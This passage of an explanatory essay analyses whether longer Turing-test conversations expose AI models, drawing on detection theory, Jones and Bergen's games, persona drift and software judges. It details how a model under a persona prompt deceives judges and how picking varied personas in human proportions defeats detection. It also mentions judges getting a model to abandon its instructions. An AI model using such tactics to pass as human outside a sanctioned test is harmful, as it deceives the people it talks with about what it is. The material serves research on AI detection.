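| 51.6% | 0.0005 | 5,300 | 9,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

These values of D are only illustrations. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, 53 questions would take a little over an hour and 530 would take about twelve hours. Halving the gap, say to 52.5% against 50%, requires about four times as many replies, while cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% requires only 70% more. The judge can't be completely certain, though, unless the witness gives a reply that no human, or no machine, could give.

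The numbers are also averages. When D is 0.005, a single answer moves the total by about 0.1 up or down, twenty times the average drift per answer, so some tests would end within 200 replies and others would run past 1,000. A three-party test needs roughly half as many questions, because each question brings a reply from both witnesses and each reply is evidence about which is which.

Longer replies also help the judge. Barnett and Besiroglu and Liu count evidence by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. On their model, a 200-word answer gives about as much evidence as ten 20-word answers. Removing the cap on reply length would therefore help the judge in much the same way as removing the cap on the number of replies.

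### Raising D and lowering it

An adversarial judge can raise D by choosing what to ask about. Suppose the machine's replies have a D of zero in small talk but 0.05 on questions about family quarrels. A judge who spends nine messages out of ten on small talk and the rest on quarrels gets an average D of 0.005 and needs 530 replies, while a judge who asks only about quarrels needs 53. Gundlach and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that focusing narrowly on specialised knowledge would separate two models with less text than a random sample would.

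Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, adds that the judge can choose each question in the light of earlier answers. This can't hurt, because the judge can still use a fixed list. But finding good questions takes work. *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (2026) considers an evaluator who picks prompts one by one to work out which of several language models is answering. It treats the effort of building the prompts as a separate problem that comes before the test. French's judge does this kind of work by surveying people in advance.

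Developers train language models to predict human text, which reduces the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that this loss is the unpredictability of human writing itself plus D, so training directly reduces D. Under the scaling formula that they and Liu use, D keeps shrinking as developers use more computing power but reaches zero only with an infinite amount. Liu calculated that a hundred times more computing power would double the length of conversation in which a model could go undetected, and that GPT-4 would go undetected for about 150 words.

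The forecast of 150 words depends on a rough guess about how good human judges are, and the formula describes models that learn only by predicting text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their own model, built on the same formula, holds when developers also train on machine-made data or by trial and error. Such training could make a model much more capable but less like a person. The useful part of the argument is that the judge will eventually tell the human from the machine if any D above zero remains and every new reply brings the same amount of fresh evidence.

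### A limit on detection, and the reply to it

In 2023 two groups that included computer scientists at the University of Maryland seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether anyone can reliably detect machine text. Both used the total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that the machine's text falls in the set and the probability that the human's does. It runs from 0, when they write exactly alike, to 1, when no text could come from both. Schnell explains that a judge who sees one text and starts with even odds is wrong at least ½(1 − TV) of the time, or 40% if TV is 0.2.

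In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a machine's text as more machine-like than a human's. AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of machine and human text. In a three-party test, a judge who scores each transcript separately and picks the less machine-like one as human has an accuracy equal to AUROC. If TV is 0.2, such a judge would be right at most 68% of the time, and the machine would win at least 32% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, the judge would need a TV of at least 0.55.

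Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to fall as models improve. They could not measure it for real text because there are too many possible texts. Instead, they measured it in an artificial language and estimated it for versions of GPT-2 after sorting the vocabulary into five groups. Larger models came closer to the target in both cases. These tests are much simpler than conversation, but the theorem holds for any two sources of text, including a single person and a machine that has learned to mimic that person.

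Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a judge can collect more text. For example, someone who suspects a Twitter account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. They showed that as the number of independent samples grows, the TV for all of them together approaches 1 exponentially fast, even if it is small for each sample. The number of samples the judge needs is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single sample. In one of their experiments, giving a software detector two independent passages instead of one raised AUROC from 73% to 97%.

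Both groups are right, because the limit applies to a fixed amount of text and the counterargument is about adding more. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) also uses, implies that the KL divergence (D) is at least 2 × TV², where TV is the total variation distance. Suppose each reply has a TV of 0.2. From a single reply, a judge in a three-party test can be right at most 68% of the time. But D is then at least 0.08, so about 33 independent replies from one witness would on average be enough for 95% accuracy.

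*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) adds text length to Sadasivan and colleagues' upper bound on AUROC and proves that the bound rises towards 1 as the text gets longer. A high upper bound doesn't show that any detector reaches it. More important for an unbounded test, Schnell warns that although extra text can never make the best possible judge worse, it drives the error to zero only under further assumptions about how human and machine text differ.

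### What the judge has to know

One assumption is that the judge knows how likely a human and the machine each are to give a particular reply. Liu points out that the ratio of the two probabilities is enough. For example, a judge can know that the machine uses the word "cat" twice as often as people do without knowing how often either uses it.

Real judges know even the ratios only vaguely, which Barnett and Besiroglu represent with a slowdown factor. A judge with a slowdown of ten gets a tenth of the evidence from each reply, and so needs 530 replies instead of 53. Liu estimated a slowdown of 5 to 14 from the two-minute online game described earlier, while a poll at the research group Epoch, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, gave a median guess of about 53 for the slowdown. A slow judge still gathers enough evidence eventually, because even a fiftieth of D is more than zero.

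A judge who is wrong about how machines answer does worse, because more questions strengthen the mistake. Suppose the judge in the yes-or-no example believes that machines are less agreeable than people and answer yes only 45% of the time. The judge then counts each yes as evidence of a human. The machine actually answers yes 55% of the time, so each reply moves the judge's total towards "human" by about 0.015 on average. After about 200 replies, the judge will typically be 95% sure that the machine is a person. The judges who picked GPT-4.5 more often than real people may have made this kind of mistake.

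One way around the problem is to use a test that needs no description of the machine. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes one in which the judge scores each new text alongside one from a stock of human writing, and bets imaginary money that the scores will differ. To limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the judge announces a machine only when one unit of money has grown to 20. This will happen eventually if the source scores differently from the stock on average. But the test treats the texts as independent samples from one source, and it works only if the human witness writes like the people in the stock.

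### Replies that repeat old evidence

Replies in a conversation depend on one another. The judge can account for this by calculating each ratio given everything said so far. If a witness has already claimed to be vegetarian, a later mention of lentils for dinner adds hardly any evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to samples that depend on one another, and found that the judge then needs more samples, especially when many belong to the same topic.

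Barnett and Besiroglu made a stronger assumption to simplify the mathematics. They treated language as if its statistics never change and one long enough sample would show everything its source can do, though they acknowledge that real language isn't like this. The assumption matters because it guarantees that a conversation keeps providing new evidence as it lengthens.

Suppose instead that the first reply has a D of 0.05 and each later reply has half as much as the one before. The total D then never exceeds 0.1, far below 2.65, however long the conversation lasts. By Pinsker's inequality, TV for the entire conversation stays below 0.23, so the best possible judge of a single witness is right at most 61% of the time. Something like this happens when all the evidence comes from one fact that the judge gradually learns, such as the witness's personality.

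### People differ from one another

In the yes-or-no example, every human answered yes to exactly half the questions, but some real people say yes more often than others. Suppose instead that people's rates are spread evenly between 40% and 60%. After 10,000 answers, the judge knows that this witness's rate is very close to 55%, which is ordinary for a person.

The earlier calculation in effect compared the machine with a crowd of people taking turns to answer. By that calculation, 10,000 answers would typically raise the odds that the judge is talking to a machine to around 10^22 to 1. If rates vary from person to person, the same 10,000 answers cannot raise those odds above about 16 to 1, even if the judge knows that the machine's rate is always 55%.

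This limit has a general form. A "type" of person is a complete way of conversing, which sets the probability of each reply at every point in the conversation. Suppose the machine exactly imitates one type, which makes up a share w of humanity.

1. If the witness is the machine, the probability of the transcript is p, the probability that someone of this type would produce it.
2. If the witness is a randomly chosen human, the probability is at least w × p. The human has a chance w of being this type, and the other types can only add to the total.
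3. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most p ÷ (w × p), which is 1/w.

None of these steps depends on the questions or their number, so the limit is the same after ten replies as after ten million. The limit does not always prevent the judge from identifying the machine. A judge who knows which type the machine plays can say "machine" whenever the witness turns out to be that type, and will be wrong only about humans of that type. With enough questions and even odds at the start, the judge's accuracy levels off at 100% minus half of w.

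| Share of people who are this type | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Best accuracy, however long the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.95% |

A machine that always plays the same rare character is easy to catch if the judge knows the character. A judge can learn it by playing more than one game. For example, if a bus driver who broke an arm falling off a neighbour's shed appears in two games in a row, each time alongside a different human, the judge can tell that the bus driver is the machine.

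If a machine picks a new type of person to play in every game, and picks each type as often as it occurs among people, it is exactly as likely to produce any given transcript as a randomly chosen human is. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, and neither longer games nor more games will help the judge. If the machine picks types in the wrong proportions, the judge can learn to do better than chance. Suppose the machine plays a shy young person in half its games, although only 1% of people are of that type, and otherwise follows the true proportions. A witness of that type is 50 times as likely to be the machine as a human, and a judge who has learned this will be right in about 75% of two-party games.

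Existing experiments mostly give the machine one character. GPT-4.5 played the same shy young person in all the games where it had a persona prompt. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which reused transcripts from those games, lists the lack of variety among the machine's personas as a limitation. Judges who played many of these games and learned the results could come to recognise the character. Habits that show through the persona could also give the machine away, because a prompt of a few lines doesn't make a language model match any type of person exactly.

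Writers on detection disagree about whether the variety in human writing helps the judge or the machine. Chakraborty and colleagues think it helps the judge, because a model can hardly match the full range of human writing. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that it helps the machine, because an assessor who has one essay doesn't know how that student normally writes. Suppose 10% of students write so much like an AI that the TV between their essays and the AI's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest ones. If a university limits each student's risk of a false accusation to 1%, and the student who writes most like the AI is at a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

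Garland's figures are illustrations, and they apply to a single essay whose author can't be questioned. Questioning would usually widen the gap between that student and the AI, but not if the student would answer every question with the same probabilities as the AI. Chakraborty and colleagues have a point that a machine needs to match the full range of people if it plays many games against a judge who remembers them. In a single game against a judge who knows nothing about the machine, it needs to match only one believable person.

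### What each view now has to show

To show that a long enough conversation exposes every machine, one has to find a difference that lies outside the human range. Being slightly more agreeable than average isn't enough, because many people are. If a machine had a habit that no person has, and the habit showed through every character it played, the judge's evidence would keep growing without limit. Such a habit might be never tiring, or recalling the early part of a conversation in a way no human memory could.

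The opposite view requires less than the simulation argument offers, because the machine doesn't have to copy a particular brain. It has to respond as a plausible individual, and as a different one in the next conversation. It shouldn't copy the average person, who may not exist. It still has to do this exactly, or the remaining differences will add up. But small errors in imitating one person may do no harm, because the result can be a realistic imitation of someone else.

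The width of the human range depends on the rules. If the judge knows that the human witness is their sister, there is only one type of human to consider, and the limit of 1/w does not protect a machine that plays anyone else. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules forbid judges to know the human witnesses, so the machine may pose as almost anyone. But the judges interview it three times in each trial, and if they compared notes across trials, they could learn whether it always plays the same character.

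## What experiments show about longer conversations

If small differences between a machine and a person add up, judges should do better the longer they talk. Most experiments can't test this because they use one fixed length, usually a few minutes. The best direct comparison comes from Jones and Bergen, who ran the same game for five minutes and then for fifteen.

### From five minutes to fifteen

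For the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 Prolific workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge messaged the human and the machine at the same time on a split screen, then chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Nobody told the judges whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. The two groups played 1,023 usable games.

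The language models worked from one of two prompts. The shorter one contained instructions to convince the judge in a Turing test that the model was human, along with background that the human players would have, such as recent news and, for the student games, the psychology courses then on offer. The persona prompt added the character of the shy young person who uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and the two strongest models after trying five prompts and seven models in a pilot study. GPT-4.5's win rate was 73% with the persona and 36% without it, and LLaMA-3.1-405B's was 56% with it and 38% without.

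The table breaks down the win rates by group and adds the later fifteen-minute games.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
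| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. Its instructions probably explain this, since judges in an earlier two-party test took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time when it was given a persona. In UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

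In the fifteen-minute version, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, and judges could not finish early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The median conversation had 22 messages, or 11 questions to each witness, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games, LLaMA 84 of 151 and ELIZA 16 of 95. Jones and Bergen concluded that both language models still passed and that time pressure did not explain the earlier results.

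The extra ten minutes may still have helped the judges a little. Against Prolific workers, LLaMA's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. If time made no difference, chance would produce a change as large as either of these about one time in ten. The longer games also had different judges, who played at a later date and may have had different ideas about how chatbots write. The drops are therefore weak evidence that longer games help judges. GPT-5's results provide no further evidence because nobody tested it at five minutes.

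Jones and Bergen also looked for an effect of length within each study. In the five-minute games, where a judge could stop early, accuracy rose slightly with duration, but the increase could be due to chance. Judges who talked longer did better against LLaMA and worse against ELIZA. The number of messages made no reliable difference in either study. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of length, because judges may have ended short games when they were already sure, and the number of messages in a fixed fifteen minutes mostly depends on how fast the players type.

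### What judges did with the time

In the five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of their conversations and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked witnesses whether they were human in 19% of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to make the model abandon its instructions. Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics worked or whether good judges happened to use them.

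Questions about human experiences were among the least effective at telling humans from machines. This counts against Kapor, who expected a machine without a body or emotions to fail on these subjects. Jones and Bergen attribute this result to how much people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, which gives a model plenty to copy. But their judges each asked only a few such questions, while French's method requires 50 to 100 and a survey to compare the answers against.

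When judges explained their verdicts, 27% of the reasons concerned the witness's writing style and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Many judges said they just had a feeling. Such impressions form within a few messages and may not improve much in a longer conversation.

In the fifteen-minute games, judges' accuracy did not depend reliably on their age, gender, education, knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use. None of the traits that Jones and Bergen measured had a consistent effect across the two five-minute groups either. But all of these judges were untrained, so practice or instruction might still help. Hager and colleagues used language models as judges instead, having them read 557 pairs of the five-minute conversations.

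### Games without a time limit

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) reported a three-party test in Finnish with no time limit. The 36 judges, tested in May 2026, each tried to tell another participant from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model newer than any in Jones and Bergen's games. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail, since it had presumably learned from much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were too unsure to be counted as either.

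Judges asked few questions in these long games. The median judge asked five, fewer than half as many as in the fifteen-minute games, and nobody asked more than 13. Judges had to ask at least three and could then stop at any time. They also spent part of the time as witnesses in someone else's game, answering that judge's questions on the same screen. A 100-minute game could therefore give the judge less evidence than one of Jones and Bergen's.

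The judges hardly used the main advantage of a long conversation, the chance that a witness will contradict something said earlier. They gave a provisional verdict after every answer. Only 9 of these 178 verdicts rested on consistency or on anything else from earlier exchanges, and those 9 were no more accurate than guesses.

Judges based a third of their verdicts on language, and those verdicts were wrong more often than right. Sixteen judges gave a total of 23 verdicts in which they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Two were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided, because the model usually wrote the more colloquial answer. More questions would not have helped a judge who kept making this mistake. Judges did somewhat better when they relied on a witness's memories, feelings and tastes, or on what they knew of the weaknesses of language models.

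The model wrote its own instructions after Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model believable. It proposed a Finnish student or worker under 36 who sometimes forgets details, dodges questions and changes their mind slightly. Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out how to appear human may therefore not apply to GPT-5.2, at least when someone asks it to.

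The software told the model how long the human's answer was, and the model had to match it. This favoured the machine by removing a clue that has exposed many chatbots, though Segersven and Henttonen say they can't tell how much it mattered. The study was also small, with 36 verdicts. If judges' true accuracy were 60%, a test of that size would usually fail to show that they did better than chance.

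### Judges stop early

People who are allowed to continue a conversation often choose not to. *Who are you?* describes a game in which the judge has to tell someone they know from an impersonator. In a trial version with twenty-minute rounds, judges reliably reached a decision within ten minutes, so the designers set the limit at ten.

They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and an archive of 434,085 messages to build an impersonator of one of the researchers. Twenty of the researcher's friends and colleagues acted as judges and picked the real researcher over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). With so few rounds, that result could be luck.

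A judge who knows the human witness should have a great advantage, but the rules removed most of it. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and risked losing their prize if they asked personal questions. A friend who could ask about last year's birthday present or a holiday together would have had far more evidence, but would have needed time to gather it.

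Language models acting as judges also stop early. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had nine language models judge one another. Each judge had to say whether its partner was another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. The instructions allowed it to question the partner "for as long as needed", with a cap of 40 turns, but no judge went beyond ten rounds.

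Mitropolsky and colleagues then fixed the number of rounds in advance, from one to eight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to recognise Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it. Claude was right 40% of the time after one round and 90% of the time with three or more. When Claude could choose when to stop, it caught Gemini in only 22 of 40 trials. This gap suggests that Claude often stopped before it had enough evidence, though the fixed-length runs were small, so the true gap may be narrower.

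Extra rounds did not help every judge. Gemini fooled one judge, a small model called Ministral 8B, nearly every time, regardless of the number of rounds. A longer conversation helps only if the judge can recognise the evidence in it.

The imitator can improve too. When Gemini could question a copy of Claude before the test, its imitation went from clearly recognisable to practically indistinguishable. In other pairings, questioning the copy first made the imitation worse, because the imitator picked up a few mannerisms and exaggerated them.

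The number of rounds may matter more in this test than in a Turing test with people. An odd reply is stronger evidence of an impostor here because all copies of Claude share the same habits, whereas people vary.

### Reading longer transcripts

An easier way to study length is to show people finished conversations. Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, found the steepest decline of these studies in how often machines passed as human as conversations grew longer. They gave each model 100 turns of a real person's chat history to imitate, and a human then chatted with it. In all, 236 people compared these conversations with ones between two humans on the same topic. The table shows how often they took the machine's conversation for the human one.

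| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 44.6% | 22.7% | 1.1% |

The model first wrote 100 turns by itself, inventing both sides of the conversation. A human then joined for the last ten turns, and the judges read only those ten. So although the result seems at first to fit the view that longer conversations expose the machine, nobody chatted with it for 110 turns.

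The judges saw the same amount of text at 10 turns and at 110, so GPT-4's score must have fallen from 38.9% to 13.3% because the model's writing changed, not because judges had more evidence. Wu and colleagues noticed that Qwen's replies had become wordy and full of odd emoji, while GPT-4 mostly agreed with whatever the other speaker said. In strictly alternating chats, Claude's messages were 2 words longer than the real person's after three turns and 17 words longer after 110, so a judge might be able to identify the machine from a single message.

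The method may also exaggerate the change. By the last ten turns, the model was working from 100 turns of its own imitation, including any earlier mistakes. In a real conversation, a human would have written half of those turns. The results are still useful as a record of what could go wrong with the models of 2024, but they can't forecast how current models would perform.

Readers did not get steadily better at telling real group discussions from machine-written ones as the discussions got longer. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one in which language models had rewritten every comment. Both discussions had the same number of comments, and each rewritten comment was about as long as the original. Readers identified the real discussion 61% of the time. They did better when GPT-4o had rewritten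 the comments (66%) than when Llama 3 70B had (56%).

Bouleimen and colleagues predicted that longer discussions would be easier to judge. They showed readers the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments. Accuracy peaked at 8 comments and fell back almost to chance at 16, but only accuracy at 8 was reliably better than accuracy at 1. There was no significant trend across all lengths. They suggest that readers may have lost concentration in the longest threads.

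If so, the result reflects the readers rather than the text, because an ideal judge can't do worse after seeing eight more comments. In a long test, though, a tired judge may do worse with more evidence. Zhang and colleagues did find a slight improvement over conversations of up to 48 messages, but those readers couldn't ask questions either.

Taking part in a conversation may help more than reading one. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 AI participants met in rooms of four, chatted for three minutes and then said who was human. The people were 72% accurate, although half of the participants they judged to be human were machines. The AI participants ran on small open models and were recognisable because they wrote messages more than three times as long as people's and sent far more of them. Three minutes was enough to notice this.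 A long conversation would matter more for a machine without such obvious habits, and Di Maio and colleagues hope to run longer sessions.

### Falling out of character

A machine that passes with a persona prompt has to maintain that persona throughout the conversation. Researchers call a gradual slide away from an assigned character "persona drift". In a longer conversation, the judge can collect more evidence of a fixed difference between the machine and a human, and may also find that the difference grows as the persona drifts.

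*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that the 2024 researchers proposed that a model gives its initial instructions less weight as the conversation grows, because they make up an ever smaller part of what it has to take into account. Training that rewards models for agreeable replies may make drift worse by pulling a sullen or awkward character back towards politeness.

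Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models drifted from their personas as the dialogues went on, especially when they also had a task to carry out, and their replies grew more like those of the same models with no persona. A dialogue of 100 rounds would take about two and a quarter hours at the pace of the fifteen-minute games.

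That finding matters if it holds in a Turing test. GPT-4.5 won its five-minute games about twice as often with the persona as without it, so a model whose persona had faded completely by the second hour might do no better than one that never had a persona. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not ask judges to tell the models from people, so nobody knows how much fading a judge would notice.

Whether a model stays in character also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activity inside models to measure how far they moved from their usual character as a helpful assistant. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. The models stayed in character when the conversation was about coding or writing, but not when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI systems are aware of themselves.

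A judge could steer a conversation to those subjects and stay there. But the models in this study were playing an assistant and drifted from that role, while a model in a Turing test starts as a made-up human. The study doesn't show whether the same subjects would make such a model sound like an assistant or like something stranger. Either could expose it, as could an abrupt change of manner.

Further training can reduce drift. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated public meetings and compared models given only instructions with models also trained on how particular speakers talk. It measured how reliably one could match lines to the right speaker early and late in a simulation. The score changed by 0.128 on average with instructions alone and by 0.080 with the extra training, which reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons. The trained models' later lines were often easier to match than their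 early ones, so the characters became clearer over time.

People's behaviour also drifts over a long conversation. A human witness who was chatty in the morning may be curt by noon, and someone who began by defending an opinion may drop it to avoid an argument. The judge would have to distinguish this from a machine losing its persona. The direction of change may help, since a tired person seldom becomes more helpful, more even-tempered and better organised.

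### The gap between fifteen minutes and two hours

A null result at fifteen minutes is weak evidence about two hours, because small differences between the machine and people become easier to detect as the judge asks more questions. Suppose again that the machine says yes to 55% of questions and people to 50%. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a judge's accuracy in a three-party test would grow as follows. The last column is for a judge who extracts only a tenth of the evidence.

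| Length | Questions to each witness | Ideal judge | Judge who gets a tenth of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 56% | 52% |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 hours | 88 | 75% | 58% |
| 12 hours | 530 | 95% | 70% |

These figures are for fixed-length tests, which need more questions than tests that stop once the evidence is strong enough. They are calculated as if every reply brought new evidence and all people answered alike, so they overstate how well a judge would do.

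Even so, an experiment of ordinary size could not reliably distinguish the slower judge's 53% at fifteen minutes from guessing. That would take about 1,700 games, and Jones and Bergen had about 150 for each language model. Yet the same judge would be right 70% of the time after twelve hours, so a short test can miss a real difference that grows steadily with time.

The real judges did worse than this imaginary one. In fifteen-minute games, they picked the human only 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMA. Chance could explain the result for LLaMA, but the result for GPT-5 suggests that some judges had a mistaken idea of how people and machines write. Longer games could make this worse, since a mistaken judge grows more confident with every reply. They could also help, if the judge had time to notice that something didn't fit and try another approach. Fifteen-minute experiments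 can't show which would happen.

Jones and Bergen also did not test long questions, though an unbounded test allows questions of any length. They limited each message to 300 characters, and the median judge sent 11 messages, so that judge could write at most 3,300 characters, or roughly 600 words, to each witness in the whole game.

Jones and Bergen call for tests of an hour or several hours. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the five-minute results are also limited because the judges were strangers to the witnesses and were not recruited to be adversarial. The Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes, but the judges asked so few questions that the extra time tested very little. None of these experiments gave judges two hours of steady questioning with each witness, as the Kurzweil–Kapor bet does, and none ran over several days, which would give a witness time to sleep and forget.

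The experiments also don't cover the newest models. The most recent ones that these live tests compared with human witnesses were GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took part only in the test where models imitated one another, and their developers have since released stronger models. Newer models may hold a persona for longer or be better at noticing what a suspicious judge is looking for. The measurements of drift come from older models, so a two-hour test with a current one could turn out either way.

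## How much the judge's skill and knowledge matter

GPT-5 won 59% of its fifteen-minute games, which could mean that its messages contained no clues that it was a machine or that the judges missed them. Segersven and Henttonen concede that low accuracy in their Finnish games could likewise come from skilful imitation or poor judging. If GPT-5's judges missed clues, a better judge might have caught it in the same fifteen minutes.

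### Clues that people overlook

Zhao and colleagues separately measured how much evidence the text contained and how much of it the judges used. They collected responses to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, some from people and some from GPT-4 or GPT-5. The judges, who included more than 3,800 people, saw a story with one human response and one machine response. On some trials they picked the response they thought was the human's, and on others the machine's.

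To find out what revealed the source of a response, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to guess it from a dozen features, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. The model was right about 98% of the time with GPT-4 and 92.5% with GPT-5. GPT-4 wrote longer and more repetitive responses than people did, with fewer typing errors. Length was a much weaker clue for GPT-5, but punctuation and the lack of typing errors were stronger ones.

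People used little of this evidence. The table shows each judge's sensitivity, a score that is 0 for guessing and rises as the judge gets better. Depending on the method of calculation, a judge who scores 0.27 is right about 55% to 58% of the time, and one who scores 2 is right about 84% to 92% of the time.

| Judge and task | Responses by GPT-4 | Responses by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People, picking the machine | 1.36 | 0.77 |
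| People, picking the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same model, picking the machine | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same model, picking the human | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5 harder to recognise than GPT-4, and GPT-5 was also a far better judge. GPT-4's negative score means that it did worse than guessing. When it had to pick the human, it usually picked the machine, because it took a longer response as a sign of a person. Length was the most useful feature, but a longer response was actually a sign of the machine.

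Given one human response and one machine response, people were better at finding the machine than the human, and with GPT-5 the gap was large. An ideal judge would do equally well at both tasks, since identifying one response also identifies the other. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to pick the human. Asking them to pick the machine might have raised their scores, although this effect was found with short written responses and may not carry over to live conversation.

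The statistical model's 92.5% is a minimum for the achievable accuracy, because a better model might find clues that this one ignores. If the model had scored 50%, its dozen features would have been useless, but other clues could still have existed.

GPT-5's method would also be hard to teach to people. Zhao and colleagues asked the judges to explain their choices, and GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. People's explanations matched their choices better, though their choices were worse.

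### Software judging real games

*Inverse Turing Bench*, a benchmark by Hager and colleagues, is closer than responses to stories to a conversation in which a machine is trying to pass as human. Its 557 pairs of dialogues are transcripts of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. In each pair, the same judge had questioned one human and one machine. Hager and colleagues gave the transcripts to other judges, mostly language models, to identify the human in each pair. None of the models in the table below had practised on the transcripts.

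| Judge | Right answers |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, reading only the witnesses' messages | 89.4% |
| GPTZero, reading whole dialogues | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% |
| The people who had asked the questions | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9% |

With GPTZero as the judge, the machines' combined win rate would have been about 11% instead of 45%. Accuracy that high requires a total variation distance of at least 0.54 between the human and machine transcripts, by a limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved. The five-minute chats, mostly small talk, therefore contained evidence of which was which, and the human judges missed nearly all of it.

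GPTZero is a commercial program for detecting machine-written text. Such programs estimate how likely a language model would be to write each chunk of a text, given what came before, and treat consistently likely text as machine-written. But DetectGPT, an older program that also uses these probabilities, was right only 46% of the time when a small language model from 2022 did the scoring.

GPTZero was right 77% of the time when it labelled one dialogue at a time and 89% of the time when it picked the more human-looking of two dialogues. Including the judge's messages made it slightly less accurate, presumably because a person wrote those messages in both dialogues.

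In 1996, Watt suggested using a machine as the judge. Watt thought a machine that judged about as well as people must understand minds in something like the way people do. Hager and colleagues now doubt this, since GPTZero judges far better than people by calculating probabilities.

The benchmark probably overstates the newest judges' skill. The witnesses were ELIZA, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B, all released before the best judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may have been trained on text from these older models. A judge might do much worse against a machine of its own generation.

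In another respect, the benchmark may underrate software judges, because they could only read answers to questions that human judges had thought of, and few of those judges asked anything strange or probing. A program that chose its own questions could look for the subjects on which people and machines differ most. The models that questioned one another in the experiment by Mitropolsky and colleagues did choose their own questions, but they tended to stop too soon.

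### What a persona hides

The persona prompt, which made a model play a shy young person who uses slang, fooled both people and language models. Hager and colleagues compared the games in which the machine had this prompt, roughly half of the total, with the rest.

| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
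| The people who had asked the questions | 68.5% | 39.9% |

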